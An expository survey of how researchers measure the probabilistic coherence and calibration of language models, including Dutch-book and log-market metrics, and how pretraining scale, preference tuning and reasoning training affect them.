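# Whether scale, preference tuning and reasoning training make language models more probabilistically coherent

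## Coherence, calibration and accuracy in a language model's probabilities

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. People also ask these models for probabilities about the world, such as whether a patient has a disease, a document supports a claim, or a party will win an election. These probabilities can be judged in three separate ways. They are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, which anyone can check without knowing what is true. They are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. Accuracy applies to both answers and probabilities. An answer is accurate if it is right, and a probability is accurate if it is close to 1 for a true claim or close to 0 for a false one.

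Developers have improved language models mainly by making them larger, tuning them on human preferences and, more recently, training them to reason in writing before answering. Most evaluations measure only accuracy and calibration, so they don't show whether these changes also make the models' probabilities more coherent. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives an example of the incoherence they can miss. A system puts the probability that a document supports a claim at 0.7 and, when asked separately, the probability that it does not at 0.6. A program that acts on any probability above 0.5 would then accept either statement, depending on how the question was worded.

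### The rules of probability

P(A) is the probability of A, and P(A|B) is the probability of A supposing B is true. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, and tests of language models rely mostly on five further rules.

- Complement: P(A) + P(not A) = 1. A forecaster who gives rain 0.3 must give no rain 0.7.
- Additivity: if A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). With 0.5 for a home win and 0.2 for a draw, "the home side does not lose" must get 0.7.
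- Conjunction: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), which can never exceed P(A). If rain has 0.4, and strong wind has 0.5 when it rains, rain with strong wind has 0.2.
- Total probability: P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not B)P(not B). If a bill passes with probability 0.5 under one government and 0.1 under its rival, and the first has a 0.6 chance of office, the bill has 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34.
- Bayes' rule: P(H|E) = P(E|H)P(H)/P(E), where H is a hypothesis and E the evidence. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test flags 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not, a positive result raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.009/0.0585, about 0.15.

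The rules of probability govern how answers fit together but barely restrict any single answer. A forecaster can give rain any probability from 0 to 1, as long as the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. A forecaster who breaks these rules will accept as fair a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Bayes' rule specifies how probabilities should change with new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) adds evidence to a model's prompt and compares the change in its probabilities with the change the theorem requires.

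### How the three properties come apart

*On Individual Risk* (2014) defines the weakest form of calibration, overall calibration, by comparing the average forecast over a long run with the proportion of events that occur. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day passes, and so does someone who forecasts 0% or 100% and is always right. Because overall calibration doesn't distinguish between these forecasters, tests of language models first group answers by confidence. They usually summarize the results with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the proportion of correct answers in each group, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gap is 0.1 in the first group and zero in the second, so the error is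 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A model can have a low calibration error without knowing anything about the answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system that guesses at random on yes/no questions and reports 50% each time is perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore often add the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), where lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a constant 50% always scores 0.25. The Brier score improves both with calibration and with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Accuracy, the share of right answers, is a separate measure. A model that answers every question correctly while claiming 60% confidence is fully accurate but has a calibration error of 0.4.

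Good calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Suppose that exactly one of three things, X, Y and Z, must happen, and a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to each of six claims: X, Y, Z, "X or Y", "X or Z" and "Y or Z". Three of the six claims will be true whatever happens. If X happens, for example, the true claims are X, "X or Y" and "X or Z". The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because half of the claims given 0.5 come true. But they are incoherent, because the probabilities of X, Y and Z sum to 1.5 and additivity requires them to sum to 1.

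The example depends on pooling the six claims. If the same situation recurs many times and calibration has to hold for each claim separately, X, Y and Z would each have to happen half the time, which is impossible when only one of them can happen at once. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves the general result that calibration on every question separately makes the answers coherent on average. The answers can still be incoherent in individual cases. For example, a town might have equal numbers of cloudy and clear mornings, with rain on 80% of the cloudy ones and 20% of the clear ones. A forecaster there looks at the sky when asked about rain and answers 0.8 or 0.2, but uses the yearly average when asked about a dry day and always answers 0.5. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but they sum to 1.3 on a cloudy morning and 0.7 on a clear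 one, which averages to 1 over the year.

A calibration check catches this forecaster only if it covers only cloudy mornings, when the forecast chance of staying dry is 50% but the town stays dry 20% of the time. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proves a related result, that calibration on certain sets of related events requires a predictor to obey the probability axioms. Calibration and coherence are therefore linked, but using calibration to detect incoherence takes a far more demanding test than the pooled score that evaluations usually report.

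Coherent probabilities can still be badly calibrated and inaccurate. Suppose a forecaster is certain of X, and so gives a probability of 1 to X, "X or Y" and "X or Z", and 0 to Y, Z and "Y or Z". These probabilities satisfy every coherence rule. But if Y happens in every repetition, only one in three of the claims given 1 is true, and two in three of the claims given 0 are true. In a milder case, a forecaster always gives X, Y and Z a third each. Li and colleagues point out that such answers pass every coherence check but give no information about the case at hand.

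The statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule must assign probability 1 to their forecasts matching the observed frequencies in the long run. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) shows that this certainty gives an outside observer little reason to expect good calibration. In one of its examples, it snows exactly when the forecaster has put the chance of snow below 0.5, so even a coherent forecaster is badly calibrated.

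### Three ways to read a probability from a model

We can learn a human forecaster's probabilities by asking for them, but there are several ways to estimate a language model's. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) sorts these into three groups.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output layer computes a probability for every token that might come next. To use these token probabilities, a researcher can ask "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and record the probability of "yes". A stated probability is a number that the model writes when someone asks how likely a claim is. A researcher can also ask the same question many times and calculate how often the model gives a particular answer. If it answers "yes" in 95 runs out of 100, the share is 0.95.

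None of these directly measures confidence in a claim. Token probabilities attach to words, and a model can agree with "yes", "sure" or "absolutely". In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) propose adding up the probability of all the ways of agreeing and dividing by the total for agreeing and disagreeing. A model that puts 0.60 on agreement, 0.20 on disagreement and 0.20 on evasive replies would then assign the claim a probability of 0.75. Keeling and Street object that "probably" and "unsure" neither agree nor disagree but still express an attitude to the claim, and they see no obvious way to combine, say, 70% on "yes" with 12% on "probably" into a single number. Hofweber's group would leave out such hedged replies because those replies comment on the speaker's own state of mind. That answers the objection, but if a model hedges often, its probability would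 be calculated from only a small part of its output.

Paraphrasing the question or changing the instruction around it can also change an answer's token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held a model's answer fixed and varied only the text before it. In some settings, this shifted the token probability enough to change whether it or the stated probability was better calibrated.

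The results of repeated sampling also depend on settings that the user controls. The output layer computes a score x for each token and converts the scores into probabilities by the formula p = exp(x/T) / Σ exp(x/T), where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. If only two answers are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, the favoured answer appears in 94% of runs at T = 0.5 and 67% at T = 2, although the model itself is unchanged. At T = 1, and with no unlikely tokens cut off, the share of runs that give a one-word answer converges on its token probability. Longer answers bring back the problem of synonyms, since someone has to decide which wordings count as the same answer.

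A language model's stated probability is sampled text, so asking again may produce a different number. It may also differ from the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports an audit in which average stated confidence exceeded average token probability by 25 to 60 percentage points on the same questions. Results about coherence or calibration therefore depend on both the model and the method used to read its probabilities. They also depend on the form of the question. Token probabilities over the options of one multiple-choice question, rescaled to sum to 1, automatically satisfy additivity, but probabilities from separate yes/no questions about the same options may not.

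### Whether the numbers are beliefs

Philosophers use the word credence for a degree of belief, and they disagree about whether language models have any. Hofweber and colleagues set out a sceptical argument. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text are defective only if they predict the text badly, even if they misrepresent the world. On this argument, it is odd to demand coherence of such a model, since the text it learns from contradicts itself. Keeling and Street consider credences in models plausible, but they find the evidence inconclusive and doubt that the three readings would track credences even if models had them.

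The same argument from Hofweber's group allows that a model's internal states may count as beliefs once human raters reward truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of the function of those states. The group acknowledges the worry that raters reward what they take to be true, which may be false. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, also argue that suitably trained models can hold degrees of belief, based on small models that they trained on an artificial language.

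Others set aside the nature of belief and ask whether the word helps predict behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a model 16 differently worded requests about each case, some for probabilities and some for decisions. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the replies, could predict the rest. For the most capable models it largely could, and they conclude that "belief" is a useful description for those models. The test covers only behaviour, so it would not persuade someone who thinks belief requires more. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) caution that the probability a model states may differ from whatever governs its decisions, which is relevant on either view of belief.

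Researchers can measure coherence without settling this dispute. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a model's answers against the rules of probability, without claiming that the model literally believes anything. The dispute does affect how to interpret a failure. Incoherence is a kind of irrationality if the model has credences, but even if it has none, incoherence is still a defect in a tool that people use for decisions.

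### What each stage of training rewards

Developers usually train a current model in stages, and each stage pulls on the probabilities differently.

The first stage of training, text prediction, produces a base model. The model receives a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns probabilities to the next token. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection. If a context continues with "yes" in 70% of cases and "no" in 30%, a model that gives "yes" probability q has an average penalty of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. This stage therefore favors probabilities that match frequencies in text, which may differ from frequencies in the world.

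Instruction tuning continues training with the same penalty on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good reply. It rewards the model for imitating the people or models that wrote the replies.

In preference tuning, raters compare or score the model's replies. In the common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward for further training. Direct methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) adjust the model from the comparisons without a separate reward network. According to Tian and colleagues, the objective, unlike that of text prediction, favours putting probability on the most preferred answers over matching the relative frequency of possible ones. If two possible replies are worth 1 and 0.8, and the model gives the better one with probability q, the average reward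 is q + 0.8(1 − q), which rises until q reaches 1. Many developers add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which keeps q below 1.

Reasoning training is also reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer, and is rewarded if the answer is correct. In this basic form, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and the model gets no extra reward for reporting how sure it is.

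In their standard forms, all four stages score a response to one prompt at a time. The output layer ensures that next-token probabilities sum to 1 within a prompt, but none of their training objectives compares the model's answer to a question with its answer to the negation of that question in another conversation. Any gain in coherence across questions that training produces is therefore a by-product.

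## How incoherence is measured

None of these training objectives compares a model's answers across conversations, so researchers have to do so themselves. They ask a model several questions with known logical relations, then compute how far its answers depart from the rules of probability. Measures differ in how many rules they cover and how heavily they count errors near 0 and 1, so the same answers can look nearly coherent on one measure and badly incoherent on another.

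### The residual of a single identity

The simplest measures test one rule at a time. To test the complement rule, Li and colleagues ask a model whether a label applies to a text and, in a separate request, whether it does not. If the two probabilities are s and n, the gap is |s + n − 1|, which is zero for a coherent model. They also average the signed value, s + n − 1, to show whether the model leans towards "yes" overall. The two averages can differ a lot because errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed one. For the stated probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model, the average gap was 0.122 and the signed average was +0.054.

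Total probability takes more questions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gives a model some records about an event X that depends on an unstated fact z, such as whether a news source is careful. Separate calls ask for the probability of X, the probability of each possible state of z, and the probability of X given each state. The residual is

r = logit P(X) − logit D, where D = Σ P(z) P(X|z)

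and logit p = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. In one item, a textile plant may close, and a newspaper that has reported on it may be careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the paper is careful, 0.114 that the plant closes if it is, and 0.374 that the plant closes if it is not. They give D = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model that gave these answers but put the probability of closure at 0.40 when asked directly would have a residual of about +0.41.

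Log-odds reveal disagreements between confident answers that look small on the probability scale. If a model gives an accident a probability of 0.001 and no accident 0.99, the answers sum to 0.991, only 0.009 short of 1, but they imply accident risks of 0.1% and 1%, a tenfold difference. In log-odds, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 33% to 50%. When both answers are close to 50%, a residual of 0.1 means they differ by roughly 2.5 percentage points.

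But log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so both studies first clip the probabilities to the range 0.01 to 0.99. Clipping turns the 0.001 in the accident example into 0.01, and the disagreement disappears. When Potash widened the range to 0.001 to 0.999, the mean residual of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.37, while no other model's mean residual changed by more than 0.02. Li and colleagues therefore rely more on a different check, which compares two systems only on questions where they gave similar probabilities.

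A small residual on one rule is weak evidence that a model satisfies the others. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its average complement gap was 0.064, but when exactly one of three labels had to apply, the sum of their probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.141. Jev gave single labels slightly too much probability, which affects one of the two probabilities in a complement pair but all three in the three-label sum.

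### The largest sure profit

A Dutch book can test all the rules together. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats a model's stated probabilities as betting prices and computes the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. A stake of b on an event the model gives probability p costs bp and pays b if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event.

The calculation starts from a list of the outcomes that the events distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 otherwise. The arbitrage profit is

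max over stakes b of ( min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j, the minimum over outcomes is the worst-case profit for given stakes, and the maximum over stakes is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. Finding that maximum is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the events concern a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a bet on each narrow range that pays a third of a unit, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a bet of the same size on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1,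 the bettor collects a third of a unit on one narrow range and pays out the same amount on the wide one. If it falls outside, no bet pays out. In both cases the bettor keeps the difference of 0.01113 per unit staked.

The measure rests on a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. It holds that a finite set of probabilities is free of Dutch books if and only if some probability distribution over the outcomes produces all of them. If such a distribution exists, every bet priced at those probabilities has an expected profit of zero under it, so no combination of bets can make money in every outcome. Conversely, if no combination of bets guarantees a profit, such a distribution must exist, so no further test of the same answers can show the model to be incoherent, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*.

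The arbitrage profit also measures how far a set of probabilities is from being coherent. It equals the smallest d for which changing each probability by at most d would make the set coherent. In the stock example, raising the probabilities of the two narrow ranges by 0.01113 each and lowering that of the wide range by the same amount closes the gap of 0.0334. With a smaller d, the three changes could not add up to 0.0334.

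In general, the largest guaranteed profit equals the distance from the model's probabilities p to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest gap on any event. Suppose a coherent forecast q is within d of p on every event. Under q, a bet with stake bᵢ has an expected profit of bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most |bᵢ|d. The absolute values of the stakes add up to at most 1, so the expected profit of the whole set is at most d, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit. By the minimax theorem, some set of bets guarantees a profit of exactly d when d is the distance to the nearest coherent forecast.

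The score depends on the cap on stakes. Without a cap, a bettor could multiply any sure profit indefinitely, so a Dutch book would show only whether the probabilities are incoherent, not by how much. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books as this kind of yes-or-no test. For example, it asks about six nested events and records a violation whenever a narrower event gets a higher probability than a wider one. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) divides the sure loss by the size of the bets, which can be measured from the point of view of the gambler, the bookmaker or a neutral party, so the same probabilities can get a range of scores.

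Capping each stake at 1, instead of capping their total, would raise the profit in the stock example from 0.01113 to 0.0334. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, a cap on each stake makes the profit equal to the total change needed to restore coherence, rather than the largest single change. Scores computed under different caps are therefore not comparable.

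Rounding limits how small an incoherence the measure can detect. Andrews and Sarkar ask for probabilities to four decimal places, so rounding moves each one by at most 0.00005 and can create at most that much profit. With two decimal places, rounding alone could create a profit of up to 0.005, more than the average of about 0.002 that they report for their main test model.

Dutch books can also exploit how a forecaster revises probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 today but expects that probability to average 0.5 after tomorrow's weather report. A bettor can profit from the difference by trading before and after the report. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that the largest loss a bettor can guarantee is D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's initial wealth, where D is the largest difference between the current and expected later probabilities of any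 event. Here D is 0.1, so the largest guaranteed loss is about 9% of that wealth.

### The logarithmic market

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) keeps the profit finite by letting prices move as the bettor trades, instead of capping the stakes. Its imaginary market follows a logarithmic rule, under which a trader who moves the price of a claim from p₀ to p earns log p − log p₀ if the claim is true and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it is false. The score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving a model's probabilities to new values.

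For the complement rule, suppose the model gives a to a claim and b to its negation, and the trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p. The trader's profit from both markets is

- 2 log p − log[a(1 − b)] if the claim is true,
- 2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b] if it is false.

Raising p increases the profit in the true case and reduces it in the false case, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. This gives p/(1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b). Putting that p back into either line gives

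profit = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and is guaranteed a profit of about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues chose 0.01 as the threshold at which a model fails a check. They compare a violation of this size to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election.

The table applies four measures to three pairs of answers.

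| Answers to "A" and "not A" | Gap from 1 | Log-odds residual (absolute) | Sure profit, stakes capped at 1 in total | Sure profit, logarithmic market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

The linear program gives the top and bottom rows the same score, while the logarithmic market scores the bottom row more than five times as high. A fixed threshold on the market score is therefore much stricter near 0 and 1, where a model that answers 0.01 and 0.96 fails with a gap of only 0.03. The market score also shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, so cutting a gap from 0.10 to 0.01 divides the score by about a hundred.

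Paleka and colleagues apply the metric to ten rules, each linking two to four questions. Every score is a profit, so they can add scores across rules. Because each check covers only a few questions, it can miss a conflict that appears only when many answers are combined. Some checks are also easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies the complement and total-probability rules, but fails the conjunction rule, which requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "A and B".

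They also use a second score that allows for random error. It treats the forecaster as someone who simulates the world repeatedly and counts how often each event happens. For the complement rule, the score is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

and a score above 0.129 is a failure. This corresponds to a 99% confidence interval for a forecaster who runs 400 simulations, so answers of 0.5 and 0.59 just pass. The figure of 400 sets how strict the test is and is not an estimate of how noisy any particular model is.

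### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

A residual may come from noise, where answers shift with the phrasing of a question, or from a disagreement that remains however the question is phrased. Potash uses the model's own answers to estimate the noise, asking some questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that…", "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…".

The method assumes that the residual for item i in wording k is rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ, where μᵢ is the persistent part and eᵢₖ is noise with variance σ². The variance among an item's three residuals, averaged over all items, estimates σ². The mean of the three residuals, r̄ᵢ, still contains noise with variance σ²/3, so its square would overstate the persistent part. Potash subtracts this excess:

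persistent residual² = average of r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3.

A negative result counts as zero. Here is an invented example with two models and two items.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, item 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Model A, item 2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Model B, item 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Model B, item 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the first wording alone, both models have an average absolute residual of 0.4. For model A, σ² is 0.01 and the average squared mean is 0.16, so the persistent residual is √(0.16 − 0.0033), or about 0.40. For model B, σ² is 0.16 and the means are zero, so the value under the square root is −0.053, which counts as zero. Averaging over wordings would make B's answers coherent but barely help A. Subtracting a fixed correction would not help A either, because its errors on the two items have opposite signs.

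Something similar may explain a tie in Potash's results. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the same mean residual of 0.26 and similar noise, but their persistent residuals were 0.28 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40) and 0.11 (0 to 0.25). The intervals overlap, so the difference is uncertain. Setting negative results to zero also raises the estimate when the true value is small. Potash therefore counts persistent incoherence as detected only when the interval excludes zero.

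Repeating an identical question gives a less demanding control. Li and colleagues asked Jev everything twice, added the change in s to the change in n, and divided the absolute value of the sum by √2, because the difference between two noisy runs varies √2 times as much as a single run. The average, 0.013, is roughly the gap that a coherent model with the same random variation would show. Jev's complement gap was 0.064, about five times as large. But identical repeats can't detect sensitivity to wording. When the researchers replaced "not X" with "either Y or Z", which means the same thing when exactly one of the three applies, Jev's answer changed by 0.060 on average. That is almost as large as the complement gap, so some of the gap may reflect wording rather than a failure to handle negation.

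### The choice of events and sessions

Adding an event to the linear program can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, because a bettor can always ignore the new event. In the stock example, the probabilities for the two narrow ranges are coherent by themselves, and the sure profit appears only when the question about the wide range is added. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both models answered the same questions.

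Andrews and Sarkar control for the number of events by comparing sets of eight. In some sets, the joint events add up to one of the single events, such as one stock's return falling in a given range. These sets produced more incoherence than sets without this link, but their probabilities must also satisfy an extra equation, so they are a stricter test even at the same size.

Measured incoherence can also depend on whether the questions share a session. When each question goes to a separate session, the model can't see its other answers, as when different users ask related questions. When all the questions share a prompt, the model can adjust its answers to fit, for instance by subtracting an event's probability from 1 to get the probability that it won't happen. The arbitrage profit of Andrews and Sarkar's main test model fell almost to zero when one prompt contained every question about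 the next day's return. Separate sessions therefore test whether independently produced answers agree, which is a stricter test than whether a model can write a coherent list. For Jev, however, the complement gap was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent ten questions together or separately.

Separate sessions still need the same background information and instructions. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

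## Model size and pretraining

The pretraining loss rewards calibrated token probabilities, but not consistent answers to different questions. Researchers have studied the effect of size on base models' calibration far more than its effect on their coherence.

### Why text prediction favours calibration

A miscalibrated model could lower its penalty by adjusting its confidence, without learning anything new. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is 70% confident in its top answer on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. If each question has two possible answers, the average penalty, using natural logarithms, is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 60% on all of them reduces the penalty to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such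 adjustment, based only on its level of confidence, would reduce the penalty.

The theorem doesn't establish that trained models reach this point. To conclude that they do, the researchers assume that pretraining finds any improvement a network can easily learn. They can prove only weaker versions of this assumption, but it is modest, since a model can satisfy it and still be far from the best possible predictor.

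A calibrated model can also lower its penalty by telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to half of a set of questions. A small model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time is calibrated and has an average penalty of 0.693. A larger model might divide the questions into two equal groups, one where "yes" is right 90% of the time and one where it is right 10% of the time, and give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Both models are equally well calibrated, but the larger one's average penalty is 0.325. Larger models can therefore keep getting better at prediction after their calibration has stopped improving.

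### Calibration on exam questions

Early experiments found that calibration improved with model size. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four base models at Anthropic with between 0.8 and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Each prompt contained a question with lettered options, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases, and adding five solved examples to the prompt improved calibration further. Accuracy also rose with size, but the models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they were more accurate.

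The good results depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model gave that option too little probability. Giving it 20 solved examples did not help. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model only has to compare ordinary options with each other, but has to judge each one by itself when "none of the above" is included. The largest model did better when the researchers showed it one proposed answer and asked whether that answer was true. It was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. When the model had generated the proposed answer itself, calibration was poor without solved examples, and the probabilities mostly stayed close to 50%.

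*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers a better-controlled comparison of sizes. It uses Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. On ordinary text prediction, every model had an expected calibration error below 0.1, and size made little difference. Size mattered more when the models had to predict the first word of a person, place or other entity's name in a Wikipedia passage, which tests factual memory.

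Zhu and colleagues also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models of every size did only slightly better than guessing, yet calibration error fell steadily as size increased. They suggest that larger models are more aware of their own limits. But confidence also moved into a lower and narrower range, which alone could explain the result. With four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time. If its average confidence is 45%, its calibration error is about 0.20, and if its confidence drops to 30%, the error is about 0.05. The error can fall this way even if the model gets no better at telling which questions it will answer correctly.

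The researchers also followed a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through its training. Its calibration error on ordinary text settled at a low level early, while its accuracy continued to rise. In three other model families, calibration improved steadily with size, but Meta's original LLaMA models did not follow this pattern consistently.

### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of synonyms by reducing each answer to a letter, but Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration on open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, often using another language model. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and counted the model as right if that group matched the correct answer. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

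The researchers ran more than 650 such tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. When base models answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale.

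This differs from the trend Kadavath and colleagues found but fits the Pythia result on ordinary text, where small models were already well calibrated. A likely explanation is that size helps most with tasks unlike most of the training text, such as choosing a letter from a list. The prompts may also matter. Nakkiran and colleagues always included five solved examples, and solved examples improved calibration in the earlier study.

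Base models lost this calibration on mathematics problems when they reasoned in writing before answering. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up well under 100% of their answers, so they were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues expected reasoning to disrupt calibration. To correct its confidence in a whole answer, a model has to adjust the probabilities of the very first words, which requires predicting which answers it is likely to reach. On a hard problem, it cannot predict this until it has worked through the steps.

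Researchers tested this explanation on five base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small add-on for each model to predict the distribution of that model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated. The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text, and the researchers would not expect it to hold for questions chosen because people commonly get them wrong.

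### Why good text prediction can be incoherent

A model can predict text perfectly and still give incoherent answers, because a question and its negation appear in different circumstances. Suppose people tend to ask whichever question they expect to be answered "yes". In the training text, "yes" might follow "Is the shop open?" in 70% of cases and "Is the shop closed?" in 60%. A perfect predictor would reproduce both frequencies, which add up to 1.3 rather than 1 when treated as probabilities about a single shop.

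A model that is calibrated on each question separately will give answers that are coherent on average only if the questions cover the same cases. Here the two frequencies come from different shops at different times. More parameters would help a model reproduce these frequencies more accurately, but they would still conflict. A larger model might become more coherent if it answered both questions from the same underlying facts, but that has to be tested.

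Betz and Richardson studied pretraining in a controlled experiment, using an artificial language with 200 names and two relations equivalent to "ranks below" and "ranks above". For each of 60 collections of text, they simulated 15 authors, each with a consistent ranking of the names, and generated 100,000 texts that never contradicted their author's ranking. The share of names whose order all the authors agreed on varied from 5% to 75%. They trained a new model of the same design on each collection, then blanked out the relation between two names and recorded the probability the model assigned to each relation.

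The complement rule was easy to satisfy in this set-up because the two relations were alternatives for the same blank. Testing whether P(A|B)P(B) equals P(B|A)P(A) was more demanding because it combines probabilities from different contexts. After pretraining, the models' probabilities were incoherent and conflicted with the logic of rankings, even though each training text was consistent.

Betz and Richardson then trained each model further on its own output, in four separate runs. At each of 300 steps, the model generated texts starting from statements it assigned high probability, then trained on those texts. Its probabilities gradually became more coherent. All the models were the same size, so the improvement came from the additional training, not from scale. Ordinary pretraining does not include this step, and a language with two relations is much simpler than English.

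### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

The most direct test of size and coherence in base models is *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, by Sohaib Imran and colleagues. It looks at how far evidence shifts a model between two possibilities, such as two favourite authors. For possibilities c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, the update that Bayes' theorem requires and the one the model makes are

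expected update = log [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

and a coherent model makes them equal. Working with ratios means that the researchers do not have to list every author the model might name.

All the probabilities are token probabilities. To get P(c₁) and P(c₂), the researchers measure the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "Charles Dickens" after the words "My favourite author is". They then put "I prefer reading subtle irony" before those words and measure the two probabilities again. To get the expected update, they reverse the order, stating the favourite author first and measuring the probability of "subtle irony" after "I prefer reading". Each measurement uses a separate run of the model.

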